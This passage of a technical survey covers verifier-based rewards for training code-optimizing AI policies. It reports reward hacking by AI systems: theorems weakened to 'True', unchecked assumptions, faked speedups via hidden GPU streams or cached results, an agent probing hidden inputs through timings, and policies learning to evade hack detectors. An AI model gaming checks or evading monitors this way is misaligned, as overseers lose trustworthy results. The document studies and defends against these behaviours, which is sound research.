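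GPT-6 Astra's proof for unrolling and path splitting would suit reinforcement learning particularly well. It covers a general transformation that copies pieces of code and redirects jumps between the copies, whichever pieces are copied and wherever the jumps lead. A policy could therefore choose how far to unroll each loop without needing a new proof, which gives it much more freedom than a list of finished passes does.

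New proofs are useful only if they prove the right statement. An audit during Wang and colleagues' translation of CompCert into Lean found that their agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", which is trivial to prove and guarantees nothing. The code still compiled without errors. If a policy can propose its own transformations, the training system has to fix the theorem statement in advance, as Trivet and LARK do.

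### Rewrites made before compilation

A verified compiler guarantees that the executable matches the source code it received, so if a model has already rewritten that source, the guarantee applies only to the rewritten version. Suppose the model deletes the final loop that handles leftover array elements and passes the result to CompCert. The machine code will skip those elements too. If the deletion also makes the program write past the end of an array, the source has undefined behavior and CompCert's correctness theorem doesn't apply.

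Verifying the whole path from the original source to the compiled code takes two proofs, one that the rewritten source refines the original and one that the compiler preserves the rewritten source's behavior. Both must use the same definition of C. A checker that treats signed overflow as undefined would accept rewrites that are wrong under CompCert's rules, which define it, so the two proofs could not be combined.

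CompCert also produces slower code than GCC. Going by Wang and colleagues' averages for small programs, a rewrite has to make CompCert's output about 1.26 times as fast just to match GCC's output for the original program.

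## Gaming the specification or the verifier

A checker proves only the statement it is given, so a valid proof earns the reward even if the statement is wrong for the task. In code optimization, the statement is usually that the candidate refines the reference program, so the reference program is the specification.

### The reference program as the specification

A reference program avoids one weakness of written specifications, which can omit a requirement by accident. For example, if a written specification requires only that a function return a sorted list, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A reference program that sorts rules this out because it specifies the output for every input.

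Equivalence checking preserves the reference program's bugs. Suppose the reference averages two unsigned 32-bit numbers by computing (a + b) / 2. If both are 3 billion, the sum wraps around and the function returns 852,516,352. A candidate that avoids the overflow returns 3 billion, so the checker rejects it and training discourages the fix. The rejection is correct, because an optimizer isn't supposed to change results, but a proof of equivalence can't establish that the averages are right.

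Undefined behaviour in the reference program allows the candidate to do anything. Suppose a C function fills a four-element local array but, through an off-by-one error, adds up five elements. Every call reads outside the array, so a candidate that immediately returns 0 refines the function and would also be the fastest in its group.

*Who checks the checkers?* (Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues) takes a stricter view for hardware equivalence checkers, which compare a chip design with a program in a language based on C++. It argues that a program with undefined behaviour isn't equivalent to any design, so a checker that reports equivalence has a bug. Someone choosing training tasks can reject programs on these grounds, though a compiler can't. Rejecting every program that could have undefined behaviour would exclude most C functions, because even adding two integers is undefined if they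 are large enough. It is more practical to state which inputs are allowed and drop a task only if one of them triggers undefined behaviour.

Stating the allowed inputs also prevents the checker from rejecting good optimizations. Suppose a function searches a list for a number by examining each element in turn. If the rest of the program always keeps the list sorted, binary search gives the same answer and needs only about 20 steps for a million elements. But if nothing in the function shows that the list is sorted, the checker also considers unsorted lists such as 3, 1, 2. The reference program finds the 3 in this list, while binary search starts at the 1 in the middle, moves right and misses it. The policy then gets no reward for a large improvement because of a counterexample that can never occur in practice.

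A condition that excludes too many inputs is worse, because the checker then accepts candidates that fail on real inputs. The checks in *LLM-Vectorizer* had this weakness because they assumed convenient array lengths. A policy that could write its own conditions could easily cheat by excluding the inputs on which its code fails.

### Specification hacking

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. One file holds the program, its specification and hints for the proof. A `requires` clause defines the allowed inputs, and an `ensures` clause defines what must be true of the result. An SMT solver tries to prove that the program meets the specification.

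A policy that can edit the whole file has several easy ways to pass verification. For a sorting task, it can weaken the guarantee from `ensures sorted(a)` to `ensures true`. It can add `requires a.Length == 0`, which limits the inputs to empty arrays. Or it can write `assume false`, a contradiction from which the solver can prove anything. The agents that translated CompCert weakened its theorems in the same way.

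In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) tried to block ways of gaming the specification or the verifier before training a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 Dafny tasks. A program earned 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. It earned nothing if it changed a `requires` or `ensures` clause or contained a known way around the verifier, such as `assume false`. On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

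Tan then read some of the answers and found that many verified programs were only a line or two long. The policy was exploiting specifications that were already weak, rather than altering them. One task concerned packing cowbells, but its specification required only that the result not be negative, so the policy returned 0. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm, and the policy called a helper function in the task's file that already calculated it. The partial credit also led the policy to drift towards standard templates that compiled without proving anything.

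The farm answer is at least correct. It resembles copying the reference program, which a speed reward can discourage by giving copies zero reward, as in LLM-VeriOpt's last stage. The cowbell problem can't arise if the reference program has one defined result for every allowed input.

Tan inspected only five tasks at each checkpoint, so it is unclear how much of the 0.581 came from such answers. To get better tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark on how well the specification matched the task, how much of the solution it gave away and how difficult the task was. Only 1,149 passed. A new training run on these peaked at a reward of 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The new tasks were harder as well as cleaner, so the drop from 0.581 doesn't measure how much hacking there had been. In a later run, the policy received Dafny's error messages and had up to four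 attempts at each task. Its share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

Tan defines the hack rate as the share of verified programs that changed the specification or used a forbidden construct. The cowbell program did neither, so it would count as an honest success. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, notes that no proof checker can catch a mistake in the specification, and recommends reviewing and testing specifications with particular care when AI writes the proofs.

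### An audit that outranks the verifier

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for a policy that writes a program and its proof from a given specification. The policy has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read the errors and submit answers, and its best submission counts.

The reward gives credit for partial proofs. To check a program, the verifier breaks the task into *proof obligations*, single statements such as "this array index is never out of bounds". Ma and colleagues count the obligations before the policy starts, using the specification with the program removed. If they counted the obligations in the policy's own program, the policy could raise its score by adding trivial ones, such as the loop invariant "true".

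They sort the obligations into categories. If category c has N_c obligations and the verifier reports e_c failures, the share proved is

r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c

The *obligation ratio* Ω is the weighted average of these shares over the categories that occur in the task:

Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c

When the policy writes both the program and the proof, the weight w_c is 1 for guarantees about the result, 0.5 for safety checks such as array bounds and for conditions that must hold when one function calls another, and 0.25 for loop invariants and termination.

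Suppose a task has four guarantees about the result, with a total weight of 1, and two safety checks, with a total weight of 0.5. A submission that fails only one guarantee proves 0.75 of the guarantees and passes all the safety checks, so Ω is (0.75 + 0.5) / 1.5, or 0.83. A submission that passes the safety checks but proves no guarantees gets 0.33. If the two groups had equal weight, it would get 0.5, which would make the easy obligations more attractive.

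An integrity audit then checks each submission for cheating. It first compares the specification with the original, ignoring harmless differences such as formatting. It also searches for constructs that make the verifier accept an obligation without proof. The final score is

s = Ω − 1.0 × A − 3.0 × P + 2.0 × V

where A is 1 if the specification has changed, P is 1 if the submission contains a forbidden construct, and V is 1 if the program verifies completely and passes the audit. Each is 0 otherwise.

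| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Specification changed | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Obligation assumed instead of proved | −2 or less |

A policy that changes the specification until everything is provable gets Ω = 1 and a score of 0. Any honest submission with an obligation ratio above zero scores higher. A submission that assumes the result it is supposed to prove scores lower than an empty one.

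Ma and colleagues describe an episode that shows why they made this last penalty so large. The policy worked out that the specification was impossible to satisfy and added an unchecked assumption, after which the verifier reported every obligation proved. Without the audit, this result would have earned the full bonus. In the next turn, the policy considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check.

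Under GRPO, a low score discourages cheating only if other rollouts in the group score higher. If three rollouts submit nothing and a fourth changes the specification and scores 0, the group mean is −1.125, so training reinforces the change. Partial credit makes such groups less common because an honest attempt usually proves something. On Dafny tasks, 10% to 45% of submissions initially failed the audit, depending on the model, and this share fell to almost zero for the largest model.

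Training raised that 35-billion-parameter model's share of verified programs from 66.1% to 93.5% on 124 held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. With a reward of 1 for a complete proof without cheating and 0 for anything else, the share reached only 71.0%. Neither reward gives credit for cheating, so the gap of 22.5 percentage points comes from partial credit, not the audit. When the policy only had to write the proof for a finished program, the two rewards did about equally well (76.7% and 75.2%). These figures come from the checkpoint with the best held-out result, which probably makes them slightly too high.

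The audit can recognise any change to the specification because it has the original, but it finds forbidden constructs by searching for a fixed list, so it would miss any construct not on the list. It also does not check whether the specification itself is adequate, so a program that returned 0 for Tan's cowbell task would receive the maximum score of 3.

These experiments concern code generation and do not reward speed. A version for code optimization could reward speed only when the proof is complete, to avoid the weakness of *E3-Rewrite*.

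### The trusted base

Even a proof of the right statement depends on its *trusted base* being correct. This base includes the checker, any solver it calls, its model of the programming language, and the link between the program in the proof and the one that runs.

The link between a verified model and the code it represents can be weak. In one experiment by Ma and colleagues, a policy had to fix reported problems in real Python projects. It wrote a patch for the project and, separately, a small program that modelled the required behaviour. The verifier checked only the model, so it proved nothing about the patch. In the last evaluation, 87.2% of the models verified, but only 72.5% of the patches passed the project's tests.

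Errors can also lie outside what a proof covers. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes an AI agent that ran over 105 million random tests on a compression library with a machine-checked proof in Lean. The agent found two flaws, one in code that had no specification and the other in the software that runs Lean programs.

SMT solvers have bugs too. *Once4All* (2025) reports 43 confirmed bugs in Z3 and cvc5. Most caused crashes, but four were soundness bugs, and three of the Z3 bugs had been there for more than six years. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) reports another 37 confirmed bugs in the same two solvers. In one case, Z3 wrongly reported that a formula could be satisfied.

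In equivalence checking, a policy can exploit a solver error only when the solver wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, because an incorrect candidate then receives a reward. The Z3 bug in *Typed Template Fuzzing* had the opposite effect, making the solver report a counterexample that was not real. An error of that kind denies a correct candidate its reward, but running both programs on the reported input would expose it.

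Proof assistants have a much smaller core to trust, but it can still have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two that made it possible to "prove" any statement, even a false one. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol helped find the first. An attacker could exploit it only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and it did not affect the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

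The second bug worked even against that tool. According to the developers' account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar used the bug to publish a false, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. The developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a bug report.

In September, the developers fixed three more soundness problems, which according to Lean were found through adversarial testing with AI. The same month, the security company Trail of Bits published *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Its nonsensical proof passed because of a fault in Lean's text handling, outside the kernel.

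One defence is to check each proof with several independently written kernels. According to a talk from Lean, there are at least four, and disagreements between them reveal bugs. One of these checkers, nanoda, did not have the bug behind the Collatz proof, but Kumar exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda at the same time, according to Lean's release notes. Using two kernels therefore makes cheating harder but does not rule it out.

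It is unclear how much these bugs matter in practice. Donaldson, who has spent years finding them, is not fully convinced that they are dangerous. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* notes that everyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could see that it cheated. The paper also bets that a false proof will survive such review within a year. Nobody reads the hundreds of thousands of proofs rewarded in training, so a false one is less likely to be caught there. These reports show that current models can find such bugs, but the people who found the Lean bugs were looking for them, and none of the reports involves a policy that learned an exploit from its reward.

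### Testing the checker before training

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) recommends *fuzzing* a reward's verifier before training begins, by testing it with generated wrong answers. The study used simple verifiers for arithmetic answers, structured tool calls and code tests, not formal checkers. Each verifier had a version with deliberate but realistic bugs and a stricter version. Answers that the buggy version accepted and the stricter one rejected pointed to the bugs.

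The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none. Since Ray planted the bugs, these rates don't show how common such faults are in real training. For arithmetic, a search that saw only the reward found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in the rest. The search chose from a fixed set of answer templates, which made the task easier than it would be for a policy writing freely.

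Making a verifier stricter can reduce the share of answers it can read. An existing open-source checker for mathematics accepted 10 of 60 answers that were wrong by Ray's standard. A stricter one accepted none, but it could read only 76% of answers, compared with 90% for the existing one. Designers of formal checkers face a similar choice when they decide which language features to support.

Testing whether a formal equivalence checker wrongly accepts programs that differ requires pairs of programs known to differ. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii created such pairs for Alive2. They generated random functions, made a small change to each, and kept the pairs that gave different results when run, all of which Alive2 should reject.

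Regehr and Livinskii also used Minotaur, a program that searches for faster LLVM code and relies on Alive2 to reject wrong versions. If Alive2 accepted a wrong version, large programs compiled with Minotaur might fail their own tests. This check is particularly relevant to reward hacking because Minotaur, like a policy, tries many candidates and keeps those that Alive2 accepts. Neither this method nor their other one found many errors in Alive2. They still suspect that it has errors in features that their tests rarely used, such as the attributes that give the optimizer extra information about a function.

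Pardalos and colleagues had more success finding bugs in three commercial hardware equivalence checkers. Their tool, Equifuzz, generates a random program without inputs, runs it to get its result, and uses the checker to test whether the program is equivalent to that result, which it always should be. They found 16 bugs, nine of which made a checker accept designs that were not equivalent. The vendors confirmed 12, including seven of those nine.

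Equifuzz initially finds only cases in which a checker wrongly rejects an equivalent pair. But the checker's counterexample includes the value it calculated, which can be used to build a pair that it wrongly accepts. In a simplified example, a checker that calculates 1 + 1 as 5 rejects the claim that 1 + 1 equals 2, then accepts the claim that 1 + 1 equals 5. Pardalos and colleagues could turn every wrong rejection they found into a wrong acceptance this way.

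A policy that sees counterexamples during training could learn to exploit errors in the checker. If the checker miscalculates the reference program's result, the policy can pass by writing code that returns the same wrong value. Ordinary tests would often expose this because they compare the candidate's output with the reference program's actual output, so it makes sense to keep running them even when a proof decides the reward.

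## Timing exploits that an equivalence proof does not stop

An equivalence proof can determine the correctness factor c in the reward r = c × f(s), but the speedup s still has to be measured. Once wrong code earns nothing, a false measurement may be the easiest remaining way to get a high reward. About 40% of the submissions that NVIDIA rejected already relied on false measurements, which the harness has to prevent by other means.

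### Proving one program and timing another

An equivalence checker analyses a file, but a candidate can load or compile more code as it runs, and the timer measures that code too. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari et al., 2026) describes two C programs that did this in a test meant for the CPU. Each stored GPU machine code as data and ran it on the GPU. The test used AMD's MI300A processor, whose CPU and GPU share one memory, so the programs didn't have to copy their inputs. A check on which devices a program uses flagged both. An equivalence checker that analysed only the C code would have found calls to an external library, but not the computation itself.

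Generating code at run time can be legitimate. In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models to convert 30 C programs to CUDA. The study's build settings targeted a generic version of the GPU, which ruled out its newest matrix instructions. Four models got around this by writing programs that compile their own kernels at run time, and all 26 solutions that used the new instructions worked this way. These kernels never passed through the harness's compiler, so an equivalence checker working on that compiler's output would have missed them.

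The defence is to build each candidate once and give the same file to the checker and the timer, with a cryptographic hash to confirm that the file has not changed in between. The harness also has to stop the program from loading or compiling any other code. Budanaz and colleagues scan the source for code that does this. In *Omokage*, building for the exact GPU would have removed the legitimate reason for the program to do so.

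The timed run must also use the same launch settings as the proof. Volta's proofs hold only for fixed tensor sizes and a fixed number of blocks, so they don't cover runs at other sizes. Volta also takes PTX as input, which NVIDIA's software then translates into machine code, so the guarantee depends on that translation being correct.

Speedup is the reference program's time divided by the candidate's, so a candidate can also gain by slowing down the reference. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) reports candidates that changed PyTorch's global precision settings. If a slower, more precise setting is still active when the harness times the reference, the candidate looks faster than it is. The harness therefore restores the required settings before timing the reference. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem in SOL-ExecBench by timing the reference separately.

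### Hiding work from the clock

A program hands work to the GPU and carries on without waiting for it, so the harness must wait for all of that work to finish before stopping the clock. After the stream exploits in *CUDA-L1*, Li and colleagues made the main stream wait for every other stream the candidate had created. This works only if the harness has a complete list of streams. Budanaz and colleagues' harness doesn't need a list because it waits for the whole device and for the CPU's parallel threads.

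Lin and colleagues wait in the same way, but also ban extra streams and monitor the number of threads. The ban makes it harder for legitimate kernels to match baselines that use several streams. Lin and colleagues accept this because large kernels usually gain little from running on more than one stream.

Waiting doesn't help if the candidate returns an object that will do the calculation later. Li and colleagues therefore check, before they stop the clock, that the output is an ordinary PyTorch tensor on the right device, with memory allocated at a valid address.

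A candidate that runs in the same Python process as the timer can also replace the timing functions. Lin and colleagues compare the memory addresses of these functions before and after each run, which protects only the functions they check. A clock in a separate process is safer, because the operating system can prevent the candidate from changing it. That process sends the input and stops its clock when the complete result arrives, so the measured time includes any delayed work. The expected answers should also stay in the separate process, because o3 found the grader's answer in the memory of its own process. However, communication between the processes adds time, which can make it hard to measure a kernel that runs for a few microseconds.

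Reported timings can reveal hidden test inputs even when the clock is secure. In HPCAgent-Bench, an agent using Qwen3.8-27B could see the speedup of each attempt but not the test inputs. It submitted programs that slept for a time calculated from those inputs, to try to infer their values from the reported speedup. It gained nothing, because the final grade used different inputs, generated from a second secret seed.

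### Carrying results over between runs

A harness runs each candidate many times to average out noise, so a program can appear faster by storing its first result and reusing it in later runs. To measure the effect, Budanaz and colleagues switched off their own defence and used the same inputs every time. A program that adds up an array then scored a speedup of 5,309 by storing the sum and returning it whenever the array's address and a few sampled elements matched. Its speedup on new inputs was 20.

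Lin and colleagues copy the inputs to a new address before every run and overwrite a 256-megabyte block of GPU memory to clear the previous run's data from the hardware cache. The new addresses stop a program that recognises inputs by address from reusing an earlier result, but a program that recognises inputs by their contents could still do so, because the copies have the same contents.

HPCAgent-Bench also changes the input contents between runs and checks the results again afterwards. The experiments used four sets of contents for one warm-up and five timed runs, so two sets appeared twice, and a program that stored every result could have reused it when a set repeated. The released version uses six sets, one for each run.

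New inputs can still share a pattern that makes the task easy, so a correct program can be fast on the inputs used for timing and slow on the rest. One task in *Omokage* was to find the shortest path between every pair of points in a network. The random distances included so many zeros that zero-length connections linked the whole network, which made every answer zero. Four models wrote programs that exploited this and ran 24 to 78 times faster than the researchers' estimate of the hardware limit.

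An equivalence proof might not have stopped this exploit. A program could check whether zero-length connections link the whole network, return zeros if they do, and otherwise run the usual algorithm, and it would be correct for every network. The researchers instead replaced the random distances with measured Internet delays. When they reran all the agents, no solution to this task beat the limit.

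### Optimizing an estimate of speed

If the reward uses a static cost estimate, such as LLM-VeriOpt's latency sum, the policy can exploit errors in the estimate instead of the clock. The defence is to time a sample of candidates on real hardware throughout training. If the estimated speedup keeps rising while the measured one doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting those errors.

The timing sample needs enough runs to rule out luck. Budanaz and colleagues cite a re-evaluation of four benchmarks in which only 6.11% of the programs labelled as fast were significantly faster than the standard version over 30 runs. Their own harness sets the speedup to 1 unless a statistical test confirms the difference.

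A kernel's running time is only an estimate of how much it speeds up the system that uses it. If a kernel accounts for 10% of a system's running time, making it twice as fast speeds up the whole system by about 5%. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures the whole system directly, using 31 tasks taken from accepted code changes in the frameworks PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang. Each generated kernel replaces the original in the framework. Where possible, the benchmark then runs unit tests and measures a complete language model's accuracy and the time the model takes to produce its first token and each later one.

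Five models released between December 2025 and March 2026 passed all the unit tests on 43.2% of tasks on average. Only 18.7% of attempts also kept the model's accuracy and ran at least 98% as fast as the developers' version. More than half of the kernels that passed the unit tests therefore failed the accuracy or speed requirement in the full system.

Such a result is hard to fake because the clock can run in a client process that sends requests and waits for tokens, and skipped work is likely to damage the model's answers. But the signal is weak compared with the noise. In the example above, a kernel that is 10% faster would improve the system by 0.9%, and Huang and colleagues' measurements varied by about 1% between runs. Whole-system timing is therefore better suited to deciding whether to accept a finished kernel than to scoring every rollout.

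### Times below the hardware's limit

Some measurements are too good to be true on any program. A processor can do only so many operations per second and move only so many bytes. Lin and colleagues use the *roofline* model, which turns these two facts into a minimum running time:

T_min = max(F / P, B / W)

F is the number of arithmetic operations, P is the most of these operations the processor can do per second, B is the number of bytes moved to and from memory, and W is the memory bandwidth.

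One example multiplies two matrices and adds a third on NVIDIA's B200. It moves about 126 megabytes and does about 54 billion operations, or 427 per byte. At 8 terabytes per second, moving the data takes at least 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes at least 0.06 milliseconds, so the whole computation can't take less than that. A candidate measured at 0.01 milliseconds would have to do more than five quadrillion operations per second, about six times what the limit allows.

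SOL-ExecBench also uses the limit in its score:

S = (T_b − T_min) / ((T − T_min) + (T_b − T_min))

Here T is the candidate's time and T_b is the time of an already optimized baseline. Matching the baseline scores 0.5, and reaching the limit scores 1. If the baseline in the example above takes 0.12 milliseconds, the impossible time of 0.01 milliseconds would score 6. Lin and colleagues therefore send any time below the limit for inspection.

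They inspect such cases because the limit can be wrong, and rejecting them automatically would have discouraged some of the best work. The limit depends only on the sizes of the tensors, so it ignores shortcuts that particular values allow. In *Omokage*, 103 solutions beat the limit without changing the algorithm and still passed the correctness tests. Of these, 66 did part of the work in a narrower number format on faster hardware units while keeping the required accuracy. The other 37 kept data on the chip across several steps of a simulation, where the limit assumed a memory access at every step. Another 15 solutions beat the limit with a different algorithm, one of them by a factor of 201.

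A looser lower limit on runtime causes fewer false alarms. HPCAgent-Bench calculates its limit using twice the memory's real peak bandwidth, and also flags speedups above 2,000x on a CPU or 16,000x on a GPU. But any such limit misses moderate fake speedups. If a kernel's true runtime is ten times the limit, a timing exploit can make it appear nine times faster without being flagged.

The checks in HPCAgent-Bench flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions, or 0.5%, for inspection by hand. The cases Budanaz and colleagues describe include the two programs that used the GPU and the attempt to read hidden inputs through the clock. The 0.5% rate is far below the 14.5% that NVIDIA rejected, but the two are not directly comparable because the agents used different models. HPCAgent-Bench also lets agents choose their numerical precision, whereas NVIDIA rejected submissions most often for lowering it.

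### Detectors that read the code

Harness defences stop known tricks, so several projects also examine the candidate's code to find new ones. *CUDA-L1* uses a language model to check the code whenever the reward jumps sharply, and gives the model the three most similar cases from a database of past hacks. An exploit with an ordinary-looking speedup would not trigger this check. Li and colleagues also time any speedup above 3x again on a second GPU, but this mainly removes measurement errors, since a working exploit would give the same result on both GPUs.

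*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* describes a two-stage detector. The first stage, static reachability analysis, lists the GPU kernels defined in the code. It then follows every name used in the entry point, and every name used in the functions they refer to, until it finds no new names. If this search reaches no kernel, the reward is zero.

The analysis catches a candidate that defines a kernel and never refers to it again. It misses a candidate that calls the kernel only under a condition that is never true, or that discards the kernel's output, because the kernel's name still appears in the code. The second stage therefore gives the code to GPT-5, with a list of known hacks and an extra category for unknown ones.

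Few error rates for detecting reward hacks are available, and they vary with the task. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking on programming-contest problems, found GPT-5 almost perfect as a judge, but notes that other researchers had less success on larger programs. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) gave two language models 453 kernels that had passed hidden tests and seemed faster than PyTorch, and the audit confirmed six hacks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* compares two detection methods on the same set of runs. The two methods together found five hacks.

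| Detector | Reported errors |
|---|---|
| Checking model with case database (Li and colleagues) | None given |
| Reachability analysis, then GPT-5 (*Fine-Tuning GPT-5*) | None given |
| GPT-5 as judge (*EvilGenie*) | One false alarm and no known misses on unambiguous problems |
| Two language models (*KernelBench-Verified*) | Six hacks confirmed in 453 kernels, misses unknown |
| Inspecting unusually high scores (METR) | Many false alarms, two of five known hacks missed |
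| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as monitor (METR) | Many false alarms, one of five known hacks missed |

False alarms matter less if suspected exploits can be tested. In *Omokage*, one language model read solutions that had passed all tests and reported 77 possible bugs. A second agent then tried to reproduce each one by running the code, and succeeded with 56. A harness could similarly check suspected timing exploits by timing the candidate again under stricter conditions.

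### Repairing the scoring or penalising the policy

METR argues against giving a rollout a low reward when a detector finds an exploit in it, because this also rewards cheating that the detector can't see. Suppose the reward is the measured speedup, an honest candidate earns 1.3, and a candidate that fakes its speedup earns 4 if undetected and 0 if caught. An obvious fake that the detector catches 90% of the time earns 0.4 on average, while a disguised one that it catches half the time earns 2, so training discourages the obvious fake but reinforces the disguise.

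METR suggests using the detector to find exploits and then fixing the scoring. If the harness waits for all work to finish, hiding work on another stream doesn't reduce the measured time, even if the code is well disguised. METR adds that obvious cheating is a useful warning about a model, and that training against a detector could remove this warning while the problem remains.

Wong and Engels (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming tasks where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. The model learned to evade even highly accurate detectors, including language-model judges and probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity). Detectors that gave the policy more information suppressed hacking better, but the policy also evaded them more often. Penalties can still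 work, since in two non-coding tasks improved detectors brought hacking back to its pre-training level in some cases.

How the penalty enters training also seems to matter. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), lowering the reward when a probe detected hacking kept the hacking rate low in all three training runs, and the probe could still detect nearly all of a fixed set of hacked answers afterwards. When the penalty was instead part of the training loss, the detectors no longer flagged any of those answers. One likely reason is that a penalty in the loss directly adjusts the internal activity that the detector reads, so the model can keep hacking while that activity changes enough to avoid detection.

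Neither an equivalence proof nor a more accurate timer will reject a candidate that leaves the main computation to PyTorch. If the task forbids this, the evaluation must also check how the candidate gets its result. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, checks this at runtime and gives credit for speed only if the measured time comes from the candidate's own kernel. A runtime check is harder to evade than a judge's reading of the source code. Instructions alone are a weaker safeguard, and *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* does not count them as enforcement.

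If only a judge can recognise a violation, penalising it may be better than letting the policy earn reward from it. A second detector that is not used in the reward can then show whether the violations have stopped or only become harder to detect.

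## What checking costs and how it is rationed

A training run scores hundreds of candidates at every step, so a checker that takes minutes per candidate can slow it down. Designers can save time by formally checking only some candidates, but this may let wrong code earn reward.

### A budget for one training step

Suppose a step produces 512 candidates, in 32 groups of 16. A solver decides 95% of them in one second each and reaches its 60-second limit on the other 5%. The mean time per candidate is

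0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 60 = 3.95 seconds

The step therefore needs about 2,020 seconds of processor time, or 32 seconds if 64 cores share the work evenly. But if each check runs on a single core, the step must wait for the slowest one and takes 60 to 72 seconds, depending on when the 26 checks that time out start.

The 5% of checks that end undecided use 76% of the processor time. In this example, lowering the time limit to 10 seconds would cut the mean time per check to 1.45 seconds without losing any verdicts. A real solver would lose some, though perhaps not many. When Lopes and colleagues raised Alive2's limit from one minute to five, it found less than 5% more proofs.

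At three minutes per check, the same step takes 24 minutes, because 64 cores need eight rounds. Checking would take almost 17 days over a run of 1,000 steps, compared with about 17 hours at one minute per step. The delay matters less if the policy can keep generating candidates while the solver works. Chambon and colleagues accepted rollouts up to 30 updates old, and with that much delay allowed, the average load of 32 seconds matters more than the slowest check.

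The next table puts published times into the same budget, as if every check took equally long and 64 could run at once.

| Checker | Time per check | 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| STOKE's validator, short code without loops | At least 0.01 seconds | At least 0.1 seconds |
| Alive2, easier LLVM rewrites | Less than 1 second | Less than 8 seconds |
| Volta, GPU kernels | Less than 3 minutes | Less than 24 minutes |
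| Trivet, the same easier LLVM rewrites | Almost 8 minutes (median) | About 1 hour |
| Rocq proofs for C-to-Rust translations | 23 minutes (mean) | About 3 hours |
| RESOLVE, GPU kernels | 143 minutes (median) | About 19 hours |

The programs differ as much as the methods do, so this comparison can't rank them. But it suggests that solvers can check small pieces of code fast enough to keep up with training, and that agents can't yet write proofs fast enough.

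### The price of agent-written proofs

Using an agent to write proofs also incurs language model fees. In tests of LARK, Zhang and colleagues spent $73 per proved kernel with GLM 5.3 and $39 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, including failed attempts. DeepSeek's tokens are cheaper, but it proved only six of 24 kernels, all simple. GLM 5.3 proved 19, so it cost about $58 per kernel attempted. Checking all 512 candidates at that price would cost almost $30,000 per step. Lean's checks would still take time if the model were free. They took 18 to 60 minutes per kernel with the smaller models and 6 to 8 minutes with Opus 5.5.

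Better models and lower prices both reduce the cost of a proof. On the five harder kernels, Opus 5.5 used an average of 107 million input tokens and 1.7 million output tokens and proved all five, while GLM 5.3 used an average of 374 million input tokens and proved only one. Most of the input is earlier conversation, which the provider reads from a cache at a discount. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists Opus 5.5's prices as $0.20 per million cached input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, a proof costs at least $56 on average. The same tokens would have cost at least $97 at the prices of the previous model, Opus 5.

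Doing more of the proof without a language model also saves money. Liao and colleagues compared Trivet, which gives the model a ready-made outline, with asking the model to write the whole proof. On cases that both solved, the outline cut the mean proof time by 75.9% and the mean cost by 88%. It also enabled 26 additional proofs.

### How the checker shapes what the policy learns

Designers also tend to drop training tasks that the checker can't handle. Fang and colleagues, for example, kept only functions on which Alive2 could verify LLVM's own optimization. Such a filter would remove about 80% of the SQLite function pairs with Alive2, and Biberstein and colleagues estimate that it would remove more than 96% of Sakana's kernels with Volta.

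These coverage figures are measurements or estimates, but the filter's effect on the policy is an inference. A policy probably learns less about the kinds of code the filter removes, and optimization may help most in code with complicated loops.

On the remaining tasks, giving no reward to undecided candidates favours changes that are easy to prove. Suppose a small change is always correct, always provable and makes the program 1.2 times as fast, while a bolder change doubles the speed but is correct only 80% of the time. If the reward equals the speedup and the checker is perfect, the bolder change earns 1.6 on average and the small one 1.2. If the checker can prove only half of the correct bolder changes, their average reward falls to 0.8, and training favours the small change. The bolder change earns more only if the checker can prove more than 75% of its correct versions.

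This shift is partly intentional in LLM-VeriOpt, where Fang and colleagues describe the goal of the correctness stage as generating "easily verifiable transformations". Inconclusive verdicts stayed at around 1.5% throughout training, so the figures don't show the policy moving away from code that Alive2 can't decide, but the rate started too low to show much of a shift.

Some of the rejected candidates would have been real improvements. In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja and colleagues had 31 vectorized loops that passed the tests but that Alive2 could neither prove correct nor refute. Of the loops it did decide, 61% were correct. If the same share of the undecided loops were correct, requiring a proof would have rejected about 19 of them wrongly. This is a rough guess, because the undecided loops may differ from the others.

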